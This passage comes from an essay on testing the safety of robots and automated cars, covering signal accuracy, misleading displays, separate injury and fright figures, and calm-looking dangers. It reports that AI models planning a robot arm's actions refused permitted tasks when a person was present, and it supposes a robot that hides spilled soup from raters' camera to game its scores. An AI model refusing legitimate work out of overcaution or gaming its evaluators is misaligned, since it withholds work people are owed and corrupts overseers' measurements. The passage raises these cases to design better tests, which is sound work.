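*H* is the share of dangerous scenes that alarm people, *F* is the share of harmless scenes that do, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If people are alarmed equally often by both kinds of scene, *d*′ is zero. Suppose researchers try two ways of reassuring people:

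| | Alarmed by dangerous scenes | Alarmed by harmless scenes | Accuracy (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Light showing where the robot will go | 85% | 15% | 2.1 |
| Soothing voice | 52% | 15% | 1.1 |

The light and the voice reduce false alarms equally, so an experiment with only harmless scenes would show no difference between them. But the light nearly doubles accuracy, while the voice leaves it unchanged and raises the share of dangers people miss from 20% to 48%.

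In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with written explanations. They gave 800 people one explanation each of an AI model's moral judgement, and most of the explanations contained a deliberate error. Confident words such as "definitely" cut the odds that someone reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. Trust ratings hardly changed, so they would not have revealed this effect on their own.

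Asking people whether they understand a robot has the same weakness. In *CoRI* (2025), 16 people rated their confidence in predicting a robot's next action. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) had 210 people watch clips of a four-legged robot and predict what it would do, as well as rate their confidence and trust. Some clips contained conflicting signals. This design can show whether a signal improves people's predictions or only raises their confidence.

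Even a truthful signal can mislead pedestrians. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed a virtual four-lane street where automated cars displayed messages. A message from a car giving way in one lane sometimes led people to misjudge the traffic in another. "Walk" misled them more often than "Braking", probably because it sounds like advice about the whole street. However, "Braking" took more of their attention. Over three-quarters of the participants researched or worked in transportation, so other pedestrians might do worse.

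Bad explanations can also cause alarm. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) found that errors in a car's explanations made people less comfortable and less confident in its driving, even though it drove equally well in every condition. Their lower confidence was mistaken in the experiment, but it might be justified on a real road, where a car that describes a cyclist as a signpost may also have failed to recognize the cyclist.

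People learn from familiarity with a robot only if they have seen enough of its behavior. A family that has watched a robot carry soup 200 times without a spill knows its usual route and speed, and has good reason to stop flinching at them. But by the usual statistical rule, 200 trips without a spill rule out only spill rates above about 1.5%, so a family that relaxes completely about the soup is calmer than the evidence justifies.

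### Testing the combined system

Developers should report injuries and frights separately. Suppose that over 10,000 trips, one robot injures two people and frightens 100, while another injures nobody and frightens 300. If an injury counts as much as 100 frights, both robots score 300, and a buyer who sees only the total can't tell which one injured people.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) lists physical and psychological safety as separate measures for automated cars, but places both in one of its four groups of measures. The paper's case study uses one measure from each group, and from this group it uses perceived safety. A developer who followed this example could publish an evaluation that looks thorough but includes no figure for collisions.

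A third figure should show how much of its work the robot completes, because a robot that does nothing won't injure or frighten anyone. *LEASH* (2026) tested AI models that plan a robot arm's actions. When a person was present, every model but one declined both tasks on the physical robot without moving the arm. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules made the models too cautious. Each result comes from a single run. However, two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had rarely declined these tasks in simulation, so a simulated test would not have revealed the problem.

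Tests should also use outcomes that were not used in training. A robot that has learned to hide the soup from the raters' camera would get excellent marks if tested with the same raters and camera. Testers could instead weigh the pot before and after each trip to measure how much soup spilled. They would need to keep that measurement out of later training and out of the choice between software versions.

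Finally, the tests should include dangerous cases that look calm. For a home robot, these could include the uncut blueberry and another of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a blanket left on a space heater. Two studies have tested such cases with cars. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people make 50 simulated crossings each, including two in which the car's display gave the wrong signal. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?* (2024), Lee, Sidorov and colleagues tested a subtler case, in which a car sometimes slowed for the traffic ahead and not for the pedestrian. They counted collisions as well as crossings, so they could see when people walked out in front of a car that wasn't stopping for them.

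A test needs many such cases. A robot that handles 20 calm-looking dangers correctly could still fail on up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% would take about 300 cases without a mistake. The cases would also have to vary, because 300 tests with blueberries would show only that the robot had learned to handle blueberries safely.
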